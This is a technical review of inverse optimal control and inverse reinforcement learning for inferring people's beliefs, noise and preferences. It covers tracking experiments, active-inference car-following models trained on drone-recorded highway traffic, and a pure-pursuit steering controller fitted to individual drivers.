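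*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to movements that do not follow linear equations, such as swinging an arm with two joints or walking in a curve. The extended method replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the path the person took. It was tested on four tasks, with 100 sets of parameter values per task and 50 simulated movements per set. It had to estimate the effort cost, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the sensory noise. The comparison method attributes variability to randomness in the choice of action and does not model noisy sight.

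| Task | Median relative error | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12% | 221% |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole on it | 41% | 382% |

The data in these tests came from the same kind of model that was then fitted to them, so the errors show how accurate the method can be when its assumptions hold, but not how well those assumptions describe a person.

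A fifth simulation most directly tests whether poor sight can be distinguished from preference. A simulated walker has to reach a target in a room with one light, and can judge its own position well only near the light. It first walks away from the target to the light, then turns back. This detour could mean that the walker needs the light to judge its position or that it likes the light. Slowing down before a blind bend is ambiguous in the same way. The simulated walker had no preference for the light. From 100 of its paths, Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to poor sight, while the comparison method wrongly inferred a preference for that side of the room.

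That result comes from a single set of values. When the group repeated the test with 100 sets, the two methods estimated the walker's liking for the light about equally well, and the comparison method located the target more accurately. The group's method had a clear advantage in estimating how poorly the walker saw, which the comparison method failed to do.

### Recorded people

Straub and Rothkopf then fitted their models to recordings of three people from the 2015 experiment by Bonnen and colleagues. Each person had followed blobs of six widths, and the width affected how visible the blob was against a noisy background. They had also taken a conventional test, comparing the positions of blobs that appeared one after the other, which gave an independent measure of their eyesight.

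The estimates correlated with the conventional measure at above 0.88 for every person, but they were too high. For the five more visible blobs, the sensory noise estimated with the ideal observer model was 3.46 times the conventional value, and the estimate from the subjective actor model was 2.39 times that value. For the faintest blob, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40.

The original paper reported 1.73 and 1.20 for the five blobs, which looked like near agreement. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, explain that their code multiplied the conventional measurements by the square root of two instead of dividing by it. The error did not affect the models fitted to tracking, but correcting it makes the comparison less convincing. Accounting for effort and unsteady hands now removes a little over 40% of the excess instead of most of it.

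The model recovers sensory noise well from simulated people, so it must be missing something that real people do. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up on a target they can barely see, or that the eye gathers light for longer when contrast is low. They also point out that conventional eyesight tests often give conflicting results, since some also depend on memory and others on attention.

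The subjective actor reproduced the timing of the movements better than the ideal observer did. Plotting the correlation between target and cursor speeds at different delays gives a curve, and the subjective actor's simulated curve had a correlation of 0.86 with the real one, compared with 0.61 for the ideal observer's. Two of the three people behaved as if the target had a velocity, though it had none.

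Clinical researchers want to make the same distinction. *Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, proposes the tracking task because a few minutes of data per person can yield estimates of motor variability, effort costs and beliefs. It cites evidence that people with major depression find physical effort more burdensome. An earlier study, *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression*, had participants drive a virtual car to a stop sign 60 times, as fast as they could without crossing the line. In a separate task, they pushed a joystick forward as soon as they saw a car move. Measuring reactions separately makes researchers less likely to mistake slow reactions for low motivation.

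### Single actions and prior beliefs

Many tasks consist of one action per trial, such as throwing a ball at a target. Finding the best action is easy for a squared cost but slow for most others, and a researcher has to repeat the calculation for every candidate value of every unknown. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, do most of this work in advance (hence "amortized") by training a small neural network to output the best action for any combination of noise, prior belief and cost. Training took ten minutes, and estimating the unknowns from 60 trials then took about ten seconds. For a squared cost, which has an exact solution, the estimates were as accurate as those obtained with that solution.

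Someone who keeps throwing short may believe that targets tend to be near, or may dislike overshooting more than undershooting. In simulations with one level of visibility, the estimates of this belief and this preference rose and fell together, so it was not possible to tell which explanation was correct from the data.

Changing the visibility helps because people rely more on their prior belief when they see poorly, while their costs stay the same. In a simulated test with effort as the cost, 45 trials at each of two noise levels gave more precise estimates of both the belief and the cost than 90 trials at a single level. The sharper display separated A from B for the same reason. For driving, this suggests that a short recording in both clear air and fog may be more informative than a longer one in clear air alone.

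The group then fitted seven cost functions to data from people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or pressed with a given force. For the example participant in each task, the data slightly favoured an asymmetric cost for the bean bag throws and did not distinguish between the costs for the puck. In the force task, the choice of cost function greatly changed the estimate of the participant's prior beliefs.

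### Costs that change during a movement

All these methods assume that a person's priorities stay fixed during a movement. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) lets them change. Two people sat in front of a vertical bar and reached for it twenty times from each of five starting postures. The researchers split each movement into equal periods and estimated how strongly the person avoided seven things in each period, including high joint speed, rapid acceleration and energy use. Their model does not include noisy sight or beliefs.

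The model was trained on ten reaches per posture from one person. With fixed weights, its predicted joint angles were off by 10.4 degrees on average. The error fell to 6.4 degrees with six periods and 5.6 degrees with eight. It was about 8 degrees on the same person's other ten reaches and about the same for the second person, whose data were not used in training.

In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 people. Weights fitted separately to each person and posture, from three reaches each, gave an error of 9.59 degrees, compared with 15.44 for an earlier method with fixed weights. The researchers report that a single set of weights fitted to everyone reduced the error by 27%, but its errors for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, which makes the reduction closer to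 a fifth. Weights fitted to each person across all postures also averaged 12.5 degrees, so for this task shared weights predicted the average path about as well as personal ones.

The flexibility that improves the fit makes the costs harder to interpret. The second study allowed a new set of seven weights for every two samples of the recording, so the weights can reproduce many details of a path whether or not the person was avoiding anything in particular. It is more informative that both studies found people avoided sharp accelerations most at the start and end of a reach.

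### If people are not optimal

Psychologists have repeatedly disputed the assumption that people act optimally. Inverse optimal control returns an answer even if that assumption is wrong. In the tracking example, every L between 0 and 1 is optimal for the effort cost c = (1 − L)/L². A person who moves 39% of the way to the target purely out of habit will therefore appear to have a c of 4, and the model will fit as well as it would if that person were acting optimally.

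A wrong belief about how the target moves can also look exactly like a dislike of effort. Person C sees as well as A and minds effort as little as B, but thinks that the target moves less than it does, with a step variance of 0.25 instead of 1. C therefore gives each glimpse less weight, and has a K of 0.39 and an L of 0.62. C's average response and sensory noise are the same as A's, so the variability is too, and every possible cursor path is exactly as probable for C as for A. A researcher who assumes that people know how the target moves will conclude that C dislikes effort four times as much as C actually does. Car following has the same problem, since either a driver's reward or the driver's beliefs about how traffic moves can explain the same braking.

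Straub and colleagues reply that their approach infers the costs and beliefs under which the behaviour would have been optimal, without claiming that people are optimal at the task the experimenter set. This is a fair answer to the charge of naivety, but it means the inferred cost is a compact description of behaviour. A researcher needs further evidence before treating it as what the person wants.

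Some of that evidence can come from the recordings. A and C behave differently once their hands are unsteady. Correcting a slip of one's own hand doesn't depend on beliefs about how the target moves, so A corrects 39% of a slip at each step and C corrects 62%. They would also differ on a sharper display. If it cut the noise variance to a quarter, C would cover 67% of a jump within two steps and A 58%. The mouse-tracking recordings that Straub and Rothkopf analysed contain both kinds of evidence, because real hands slip and each person tracked blobs of six widths.

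Another reply is to test whether models with wrong beliefs predict behaviour better than models without them. Straub and Rothkopf compared their four models with a measure that estimates how well each would predict new data, so that extra unknowns bring no automatic advantage. The subjective actor did best for all three people who tracked with a mouse, for two of three who tracked with a finger, and for the one person and three monkeys who followed a moving pattern with their eyes. The margins may be too wide, because the models treat the noise in successive video frames, sixty a second, as independent, though Straub and Rothkopf don't expect this to favour one model over another. The comparison also covers only the kinds of error they included. The estimate of sensory noise that was 2.39 times too high suggests that at least one kind is missing and has been counted as poor eyesight.

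The most demanding check of a model is to predict behaviour in conditions that were not used to fit it. The finger-tracking experiment had five conditions, which differed in how erratically the target moved. Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four of them and predicted the fifth. The subjective actor predicted it best, and its estimates of sensory noise were the most consistent. If participants had only happened to look optimal in four conditions, there would have been no particular reason for the model to predict the fifth. This check isn't possible when a planner for an automated car fits a reward to a single lane change, because there is no second condition to predict.

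## Following another car: learning beliefs and preferences from recorded traffic

In an experiment, researchers can make a target blurrier or more erratic and check whether a fitted model still predicts the person. With recorded traffic, they have to use the conditions that occur on the road. Wei and colleagues recorded a highway in China where traffic was dense and stop-and-go in one direction, and faster and sparser in the other. They estimated drivers' beliefs and preferences from the dense side and tested the fitted model on both. Their model, the Active Inference Driving Agent, follows the car ahead by choosing an acceleration every tenth of a second.

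### One glimpse and one decision

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices by a decision maker who can't see the true state of the world directly. Wei and colleagues give their simulated driver 20 hidden states, each representing a type of situation estimated from the data, such as a short gap that is shrinking fast. The driver's internal model gives the probability of each observation in each state and the probability of moving from one state to another after a given acceleration.

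At every step, the driver predicts the new state from the previous belief and the last action. A new observation then corrects the prediction:

new belief in a state = (predicted belief × likelihood of the observation in that state) / total

The total is the sum of these products over all states. Suppose there are only two states, safe and closing, and the driver's predicted belief is 0.8 safe and 0.2 closing. The image of the car ahead then grows noticeably. Under the internal model, such growth has a likelihood of 0.1 in the safe state and 0.6 in the closing state. The products are 0.08 and 0.12, which sum to 0.2, so the new belief is 0.4 safe and 0.6 closing.

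Now suppose that coasting is worth 0 when safe and −3 when closing, and that braking is worth −1 in both states because it costs time and comfort. With the new belief, coasting is worth 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8 on average, so braking is the better choice. The simulated driver doesn't always make it. The probability of an action a, given a belief b, follows a rule known as softmax:

P(a) = e^Q(b,a) / sum of e^Q(b,a′) over all actions a′

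Q(b,a) is the average value of the action under the belief. For braking, the formula gives 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.17), or 0.69. Before the glimpse it would have given 0.40. In the full model the driver chooses among 15 accelerations, and Q also includes what the driver expects to happen over the next three seconds.

Wei and colleagues derive this rule from the idea that choosing carefully takes effort. Their model gives the driver a penalty that grows as the driver's choices become less random. With the penalty's weight at 1, the value they use, the driver in the example brakes 69% of the time. A weight of 0.2 would raise that to 98%, and a weight of 5 would lower it to 54%.

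Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because the researcher can't see all their reasons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and doubt that people care about how random their own choices are. The distinction matters for recordings that pool many drivers, because a braking probability of 0.69 could describe a driver who brakes on 69 of 100 such occasions, or 100 drivers of whom 69 always brake.

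### Risk and ambiguity

Active inference replaces the hand-written values in this example with a preferred distribution, which states how often the driver would like to be in each state. The driver then chooses actions with a low expected free energy:

EFE(b,a) = E[D(b′ ‖ P̃)] + E[H(o′ given s′)]

The E in front of each bracket means an average over what may happen after the action. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the next belief b′ from the preferred distribution P̃. This term is the risk. H is entropy, which here measures how unsure the driver would be about the next observation o′ even if they knew the next state s′. This term is the ambiguity. The reward in the decision process is the negative of the total.

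Suppose the driver prefers to be in the safe state 90% of the time and in the closing state 10%. If braking leads to exactly those probabilities, its risk is zero. If coasting leads to a 50% chance of each, its risk is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Suppose also that the driver can tell correctly whether the gap is shrinking 95% of the time in clear air, but only 70% of the time in the spray behind a lorry. The ambiguity, measured as entropy, is then 0.20 in clear air and 0.61 in the spray. Staying in the spray therefore adds 0.41, almost as much as the risk of coasting, so the driver has a reason to drop back even when nothing seems wrong.

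Wei and colleagues see this trade-off as an advantage over ordinary reward-based models, but *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) gives a more qualified account. A person who plans perfectly for reward already values a glance that might prevent a crash. Expected free energy undervalues looking because it evaluates plans as if the driver would learn nothing new along the way. Its information term partly corrects this, but can also lead the driver to keep gathering information at the expense of the task. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that standard active inference obtains the highest possible reward when it plans one step ahead, but not beyond, even with exact beliefs and no randomness in the choice. A more elaborate recursive version does so over longer periods.

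The car-following model hardly uses the information term. To save computation, Wei and colleagues calculate the value of each action in each state and average these values using the current belief, as in the example with two states. This shortcut assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step, so gathering information never has any value. They acknowledge that it weakens the model's treatment of uncertainty, but expect little effect because the model's beliefs were nearly always close to certain. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, did not investigate information seeking because the task was so simple. The results therefore test a decision model with learned states and preferences, but provide little evidence about information seeking, which sets active inference apart.

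### Two drivers who brake equally often

The driver in the example, the alert driver, believes there is a 0.6 probability that the gap is closing and puts the cost of coasting in that state at 3. A fearful driver puts the cost at 6 but treats growth of the image as a much weaker sign of closing, giving it a likelihood of 0.17 instead of 0.6 when the gap is closing. After the same glimpse, the fearful driver believes there is a 0.3 probability that the gap is closing. Coasting therefore has an expected value of −1.8 for both drivers, and both brake with probability 0.69.

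If a warning light showed for certain that the gap was closing, the alert driver would brake with probability 0.88 and the fearful driver with probability 0.99. Rawat and Rust describe a case in economics where predicting behaviour under new conditions meant estimating preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little over time to predict the effect of a cut from past data. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and simulated how they would respond to tax rates that had never been tried.

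The recorded actions leave much of the model undetermined. Even if the 20 states were visible, a perfect record of how often a driver chose each of the 15 accelerations in each state would contain only 280 independent numbers, while the table of transition probabilities between states has 5,700.

Knowing the internal model would not remove all the ambiguity about rewards either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that behaviour determines rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. If a driver gained five points on entering a state and lost them on leaving it, with an adjustment for discounting, the best plan would stay the same. Wei and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by deriving all rewards from one preferred distribution over 20 states.

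### A prior that favours accurate internal models

The usual remedy in economics is to assume that people's beliefs match reality. Wei and colleagues use a softer version. They assume that a driver's preferences and internal model are independent, and that internal models which predict the recorded traffic well are more probable from the outset. The estimation then maximizes

sum of log π(action taken) + λ × sum of log σ(next observation)

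where π is the probability the model gives to the driver's recorded action, and σ is the probability that the driver's internal model gives to what the driver observed next. λ sets how strongly the researcher assumes that drivers understand traffic. At zero, only the actions count and any internal model is allowed.

The assumption makes it possible to tell the alert driver from the fearful one. The alert driver's internal model gave the growing image a probability of 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, and the fearful driver's gave it 0.11. With λ at 1, each growing image favours the alert driver by a factor of about 1.75, and ten of them by about 270. With λ at 0.2, ten favour the alert driver by only about 3. When the image does not grow, the fearful driver's internal model gives that outcome a slightly higher probability, so the total favours whichever internal model better matches how often the image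 really grows.

The inner step of the calculation finds the best policy over the next three seconds for trial values of the unknowns, and the outer step adjusts those values to raise the score. In the 2023 version, Wei and colleagues tried λ values of 0.2, 1 and 4 and chose 1 as the best compromise between predicting traffic and predicting drivers.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already estimated both parts together. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of the prior on a problem with a known answer. A simulated walker crosses a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one, and only the far corner is rewarding. With λ at 0.001, which roughly corresponds to the method of Herman and colleagues, the estimate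 gave the far corner 21% of the preference and spread much of the rest over distant squares. The estimated internal model also included diagonal shortcuts towards the goal that the grid does not allow, so in effect the method explained the walker's behaviour partly by false optimism. With λ at 0.5, the corner's share rose to 43%, most of the remainder went to neighbouring squares, and the internal model had fewer shortcuts. With λ at 10, the share was 41%, still far from the true 100%. Wei, Zeng and colleagues say that the prior eases the ambiguity "to some extent".

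The walker knew the grid, but if a real driver has a wrong internal model, a large λ will transfer the error to the preferences. For the fearful driver, a large λ would make the estimated dislike of closing about half its true strength. Two of the three people who tracked a blob with a mouse behaved as if the blob had a velocity that it lacked, so it is not safe to assume accurate internal models even for simple tasks. With recorded traffic, nobody can check the estimate against the drivers' true beliefs.

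### Three hours on 175 metres of road

The data come from INTERACTION, a public dataset of traffic filmed by drones over fixed stretches of road, which records each vehicle's position ten times a second. Wei and colleagues used 175 metres of a seven-lane highway. They kept vehicles with another car at most 60 metres ahead and excluded those merging or changing lanes. This left 1,254 trajectories in the dense lanes and 290 in the sparse ones, lasting about 14 seconds on average. They trained on 70% of the dense trajectories, or roughly 3.4 hours of driving, and tested on the other 30% and all the sparse ones.

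At each step, the active inference model receives the gap, the speed relative to the car ahead, and the growth rate of that car's image divided by the image's size. This ratio almost equals the relative speed divided by the gap, so it adds little to the other two inputs. The model receives exact measurements from the drone recordings, while a driver has to judge distance by eye. Perception in the model consists mostly of sorting these measurements into 20 categories.

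Wei and colleagues left the driver's own speed out of the model's inputs. A model that receives recent speeds can compute the last acceleration and repeat it. This predicts recorded driving well, because acceleration changes little in a tenth of a second, but the model may never start to brake when it controls the car. Machine learning researchers call this causal confusion, because the model treats a by-product of earlier decisions as their cause.

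Two cloned networks received the same three inputs. One reacted only to the current values, while the other had a memory of past observations. The Intelligent Driver Model used its usual inputs, which include the driver's own speed. The researchers trained each model 15 times from different random starting points.

### Good predictions and good driving

In the open-loop test, the models predicted each driver's next acceleration from the recorded history. In the dense lanes, the active inference model had the smallest error, followed by the network with memory, the Intelligent Driver Model and the network without memory. In the sparse lanes, the active inference model tied with both networks, and the Intelligent Driver Model had a much larger error. The published text contradicts itself by reporting both a clear lead for the active inference model and a near tie in the sparse lanes, but the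 statistical tests show that the lead was in the dense lanes.

In the 2023 version, the Intelligent Driver Model came last in the dense lanes too. In that version, Wei and colleagues scored random draws around the model's prediction, whereas in 2025 they scored the prediction itself. The fitted spread of those draws was 0.46 metres per second squared, so they would have missed by about 0.37 on average even if the prediction had been perfect. The change in scoring probably explains why the model moved from fourth place to third.

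In the closed-loop test, each model controlled a simulated car's speed on 100 trajectories from each side of the road, while the car ahead replayed its recorded movement. The researchers measured the average distance between the simulated car and the real one over each trajectory.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Rank for predicting acceleration, dense lanes | Rank for matching position, dense lanes | Crashes, dense lanes |
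|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 7,670 | 1 | 2 | Some, varying widely between training runs |
| Cloned network with memory | 6,465 | 2 | 4 | Some, varying widely between training runs |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 6 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Cloned network without memory | 4,125 | 4 | 1 | Some |

The network without memory was worst at predicting accelerations but best at matching positions, so the open-loop ranking would have been a poor basis for choosing a simulated driver. In the dense lanes, the four models had position errors of 1.8 to 2.8 metres. The network without memory also had the smallest position errors in the sparse lanes, where the active inference model again came second.

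These errors are averages over only the middle half of the trajectories, ranked by error. Excluding the extremes makes typical performance easier to compare, but it removes the worst drives, which matter most for safety. With all trajectories included, the average error of the active inference model and of the network with memory rose by about a metre. The significance tests compare 15 training runs, so they can show that a difference is unlikely to come from a lucky starting point, but not that it would hold on another road.

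None of the models crashed in the sparse lanes. In the dense lanes, the Intelligent Driver Model never crashed in any of its 15 versions, while the best versions of the learned models crashed in at most 1% of drives. A hundred drives of at most 175 metres cover less than 11 miles, so even one crash would give a rate tens of thousands of times that of police-reported crashes in the United States. The comparison is rough because the simulator counts any overlap between two cars as a crash. A hundred drives are also too few to establish that a model is safe, since a model that crashed in 3% of drives would still have about a 5% chance of completing all of them without a crash. The crash counts contradict the conclusion that active inference beat the Intelligent Driver Model on all metrics, which appears in a set of slides on the study, *Learning Active Inference Models of Perception and Control*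 (Garcia, 2023).

The Intelligent Driver Model was also a weak baseline in the sparse lanes. Its fitted maximum acceleration was 0.21 metres per second squared, so a car would need about 48 seconds to reach 10 metres per second from a standstill. Its desired speed, fitted to congested traffic, was 12.2 metres per second. The model would therefore have a driver travelling at 16 metres per second on an empty road brake at 0.4 metres per second squared, which helps to explain why its predictions in the faster lanes were too low. Wei and colleagues caution that its poor result may be specific to this data set.

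*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) lists car following among the driving tasks modelled with active inference, and describes the approach as a potential middle ground between explicit mechanisms and black-box networks. If the model's structure captures something lasting about drivers, its advantage over behaviour-cloned networks should grow when traffic changes. In this study, it predicted better than they did only in the traffic it was trained on.

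### A preferred gap of 18 metres

Wei and colleagues plotted the learned preferences of their best-performing version. The preference was strongest for a gap of about 18 metres, with no difference in speed and no growth in the image of the car ahead. They relate this to a theory that drivers seek situations in which the risk of a crash is manageable and not increasing. The recorded drivers also kept their accelerations small around these values.

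An 18-metre gap takes 1.5 seconds to cover at 12 metres per second, but 3.6 seconds at 5 and only 0.7 seconds at 25. Drivers usually keep longer gaps at higher speeds. The active inference model can't represent this because it doesn't receive the driver's speed. The Intelligent Driver Model does receive it, and when fitted to the same traffic, it settles about 5 metres behind the car ahead at 5 metres per second and about 13 metres behind at 10. The 18-metre figure is therefore probably a blend across speeds and hundreds of drivers, and shouldn't be read as the distance a typical driver wants.

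Other parts of the learned model are more plausible. Its 20 states divide situations by gap and relative speed, with finer distinctions at short gaps, where small differences matter more. At the same closing speed, the model brakes less when the gap is longer. It accelerates whenever the car ahead is pulling away, at any gap.

### A rear-end crash and its diagnosis

Wei and colleagues also replayed the model's beliefs during two of its failures. One was the recorded drive where it predicted accelerations worst. Its beliefs were almost certain throughout, but its predictions were spread over several accelerations, and at two moments they were split between distinct choices, one of which the driver had made. The researchers suggest that drivers in the same situation chose differently, or that they formed different beliefs from the same observations. The recordings aren't enough to tell which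 explanation is right, so the cause of the error remains unknown.

The other failure was a simulated rear-end crash. The model began to brake correctly, and at first its belief followed the shrinking gap. At 1.6 seconds into the drive, about three seconds before the crash, the belief stopped responding even though the image of the car ahead kept growing faster. The model then became less certain about how hard to brake and did not stop in time. The training data contained no crashes and few near-crashes, so none of the 20 states represented what the model was now observing. The model's own slightly weak braking had caused this distribution shift.

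The Intelligent Driver Model avoids this because its formula also applies to gaps that nobody recorded:

acceleration = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d_wanted/d)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, d the gap and d_wanted a target gap that grows with both speed and closing speed. With the fitted values, a driver travelling at 10 metres per second and closing on the car ahead at 3 metres per second brakes at 0.3 metres per second squared when the gap is 20 metres, at 1.7 when it is 10 metres and at 7.1 when it is 5 metres. When the gap halves, the last term quadruples. Traffic engineers built this emergency response into the formula, so it didn't have to be learned from the data.

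In the 2023 version, Wei and colleagues tested their diagnosis by replacing the learned internal model with a simple physics model that extrapolates the motion of the car ahead, while keeping the learned preferences. This eliminated all the crashes but made large position errors much more common, probably because the physics model could not represent how unpredictably the car ahead behaves. The 2025 paper omits this experiment and says only that correcting the internal model would likely prevent the crash.

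The experiment is the best evidence that the model's structure helps explain its failures, because it confirmed a prediction the researchers had made from the replay. But they changed several other things at the same time. The new version planned 0.6 seconds ahead instead of up to three, and it could choose any acceleration, while the old one had only 15 options. Wei and colleagues attribute many of the crashes partly to the coarse categories for beliefs and actions. Replacing only the internal model would have been a cleaner test.

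The rest of the case for interpretability consists of illustrations, with plots of one trained version out of 15 and replays of two drives. The 15 fits of the Intelligent Driver Model gave nearly the same values, including a desired speed of 12.2 ± 0.2 metres per second. The active inference versions crashed at widely different rates, and comparing their preferred gaps would show whether the preferred gap of 18 metres is a stable finding. No outside engineer tried to predict the model's behaviour from the plots. Plotting a cloned network with three inputs would also show when it brakes, but that network has no separate belief or preference to inspect. The active inference model does separate them, which is useful only if the λ prior has separated them correctly.

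### Drivers who cannot return to their lane

The prior matters more when the car can also drift sideways. In *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference* (2023, first presented at a workshop in 2022), Wei, Garcia and colleagues trained an earlier model to control both speed and steering. The model had 30 hidden states and was trained on 1,027 trajectories of about 13 seconds each. The basic version was trained without a reward for an accurate internal model.

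Most of the simulated drivers stayed in their lane, and none hit the car ahead. A few drifted as far as 15 metres from the lane centre and did not steer back. This happened because the states in the learned internal model had split into two groups, and the model predicted that hardly any action would lead from the undesirable group back to the desirable one. A simulated driver who had left the lane therefore expected steering to be useless.

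Wei and colleagues regard this as another type of causal confusion. The learner explains the recorded actions with an internal model that is wrong about what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. A driver who stays in the lane supplies no examples of returning to it, so a false belief that recovery is impossible does not worsen the model's fit. The ambiguity term made the problem worse because observations had a larger spread in the undesirable states, and this uncertainty did more than the preferences to make those states unattractive. The 2023 car-following version included a penalty to keep the spread from becoming too large.

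Adding a small reward for accurate predictions, with a weight of 0.01, slightly worsened the fit to recorded actions and had no noticeable effect on the driving. Better inputs helped more. Following the two-point theory of steering, the researchers gave some models the direction to a point on the lane centre 30 metres ahead and the direction to the car in front. These models strayed from the lane noticeably less than the others, although their open-loop errors were about the same. The improvement came from built-in knowledge of how people steer, which made bad states rarer but did not teach the models how to recover from them.

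### Whether 3.4 hours is a small amount

The 3.4 hours of training data are very little compared with the 8,000 hours in the scaling study of cloned networks. But the active inference model has more parameters than either cloned network in the comparison, most of them in the table of transitions between states. The training data contain about 123,000 recorded moments, or 16 per parameter, and neighbouring moments are nearly identical. The study used only one size of training set, so it doesn't show whether the model's structure reduces the need for data. Testing that would require training all four models on, say, twenty minutes, one hour and three hours of traffic, and comparing how quickly each got worse with less data.

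Each driver is also recorded only briefly, crossing the filmed stretch in about 14 seconds. The model treats the resulting 880 or so demonstrations as the work of one driver, and Wei and colleagues say future versions should capture differences between drivers. The Delft researchers, by contrast, used about eleven minutes from each person to estimate five numbers.

In *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026) aim to estimate an individual driver's parameters from a single recorded trajectory. They first train a neural network on many simulated drives with known parameters, choosing simulations where the network is least certain. The network then takes one real trajectory and returns a range of plausible parameter values for that driver. Because the simulations are based on a car-following formula and a model of its leftover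 errors, the network has far fewer unknowns to estimate from a short recording. The method describes how a driver responds to the car ahead, but does not attempt to separate the driver's beliefs from their preferences.

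## Keeping a lane: a steering assistant fitted to one driver from sixteen curves

The car-following model treated about 880 drivers as if they were one, but a lane-keeping assistant works in one person's car. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted a steering controller to each driver separately, using sixteen recorded curves per driver, and then used it to turn a real steering wheel.

The researchers recorded two drivers in a simulator with a motorised steering wheel that pushed back as a car's would. Each road was a straight followed by a left-hand bend of constant radius. The radii ranged from 100 to 250 metres and the speeds from 30 to 70 km/h. They set aside three more curves for testing.

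### An aim point on the driver's own line

The controller follows pure pursuit, a rule from robotics. The computer picks a point some distance ahead on a chosen path and steers along the circular arc that leads there:

δ = arctan(2 · L · sin α / l_d)

δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the distance between the axles (2.97 metres), α is the angle between the car's heading and the line to the aim point, and l_d is the look-ahead distance. Suppose the car is travelling parallel to its path but 30 centimetres to one side. Then sin α is 0.3 / l_d, so the correction shrinks with the square of the look-ahead distance. At 60 km/h the fitted distances were 17.9 metres for driver 1 and 8.6 metres for driver 2. The rule turns the front wheels by 0.3 degrees for driver 1 and by 1.4 degrees for driver 2.

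The Delft model also steers towards an aim point, but it has separate parameters for the look-ahead, the strength of the response and the delay. Pure pursuit uses one parameter for the first two and has no delay, so a driver who reacts late would probably be fitted as one who aims at a nearer point. The fitted distance is therefore a better guide to how firmly and how early someone steers than to where they look.

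The path itself belongs to the driver too, because people cut corners by different amounts. The preferred distance from the lane centre, positive to the left, is

offset = a + b · κ

where κ is the curvature of the road, or one divided by its radius. For driver 1, a was −0.117 metres and b was 46.1, which puts the car 7 centimetres inside the lane centre on the gentlest curve and 34 on the tightest. On the straight the controller follows the lane centre, and it moves over smoothly during the last 20 metres before the bend.

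Look-ahead distance grows with speed. To avoid assuming a formula for this growth, Kim and colleagues treat the distance at each of the nine recorded speeds as an unknown and link the nine with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here it gives higher probability to smooth curves that follow a rising trend. Two further unknowns describe how far the curve may stray from the trend and over what range of speeds it can bend, bringing the total to thirteen. With driver 1's average estimates, the deviations from the trend at 48 and 54 km/h have a correlation of 0.94, and those at 30 and 70 km/h only 0.07. A recording at one speed therefore also helps to estimate the distance at neighbouring speeds.

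### Scoring candidates by letting them drive

To score a set of trial values, the computer uses them to simulate driving all sixteen curves, starting where the driver started and keeping to the driver's recorded speed. Every 0.3 seconds, it compares the simulated car's lateral position, heading and front-wheel angle with the recording. The fitting includes this closed-loop test, so values that let the car drift score badly from the start.

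Successive readings are nearly identical, so giving each full weight would overstate the precision of the estimates. The researchers therefore assume larger errors, with a standard deviation of 0.40 metres in lateral position for driver 1.

A method called Markov chain Monte Carlo then finds which sets of values are plausible. The computer proposes a small random change to its current set. If the new set is more probable, the computer moves there. If it is a quarter as probable, the computer moves there one time in four and otherwise stays put. Over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The visited values approximate a distribution called the posterior, and the controller in the car uses their averages.

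The drawback is the long computing time. The 64 parallel chains ran for more than a million steps each, which took 179 hours on one consumer graphics card. A shorter run would have been enough, since the averages after the first 30 hours differed from the final ones by less than 0.7%.

Before applying the method to people, Kim and colleagues tested it on data from a simulated controller whose parameter values they had chosen. The 95% intervals contained the true value for all 14 quantities they checked. The estimated look-ahead distances were within 1% of the true values, and the preferred offsets within 1.3 millimetres. But the random error in lateral position had a standard deviation of 0.037 metres, less than a tenth of what the researchers assumed for driver 1. The simulated driver also followed pure pursuit exactly, and real drivers are much harder to fit.

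### Two drivers and a ridge

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, metres | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.09) |
| b, square metres | 46 (35 to 57) | 22 (16 to 28) |
| Look-ahead at 30 km/h, metres | 7.2 (5.6 to 8.9) | 4.4 (3.5 to 5.4) |
| Look-ahead at 70 km/h, metres | 21.2 (18.3 to 23.0) | 10.1 (7.7 to 12.8) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The two drivers' intervals for look-ahead distance do not overlap at any of the nine speeds. Driver 2 aims about half a second ahead at every speed, while driver 1's aim point moves out from 0.9 seconds ahead at 30 km/h to 1.1 seconds at 70 km/h. Their preferred lines are much closer together, crossing at a radius of about 150 metres and differing by about 7 centimetres at either end of the range.

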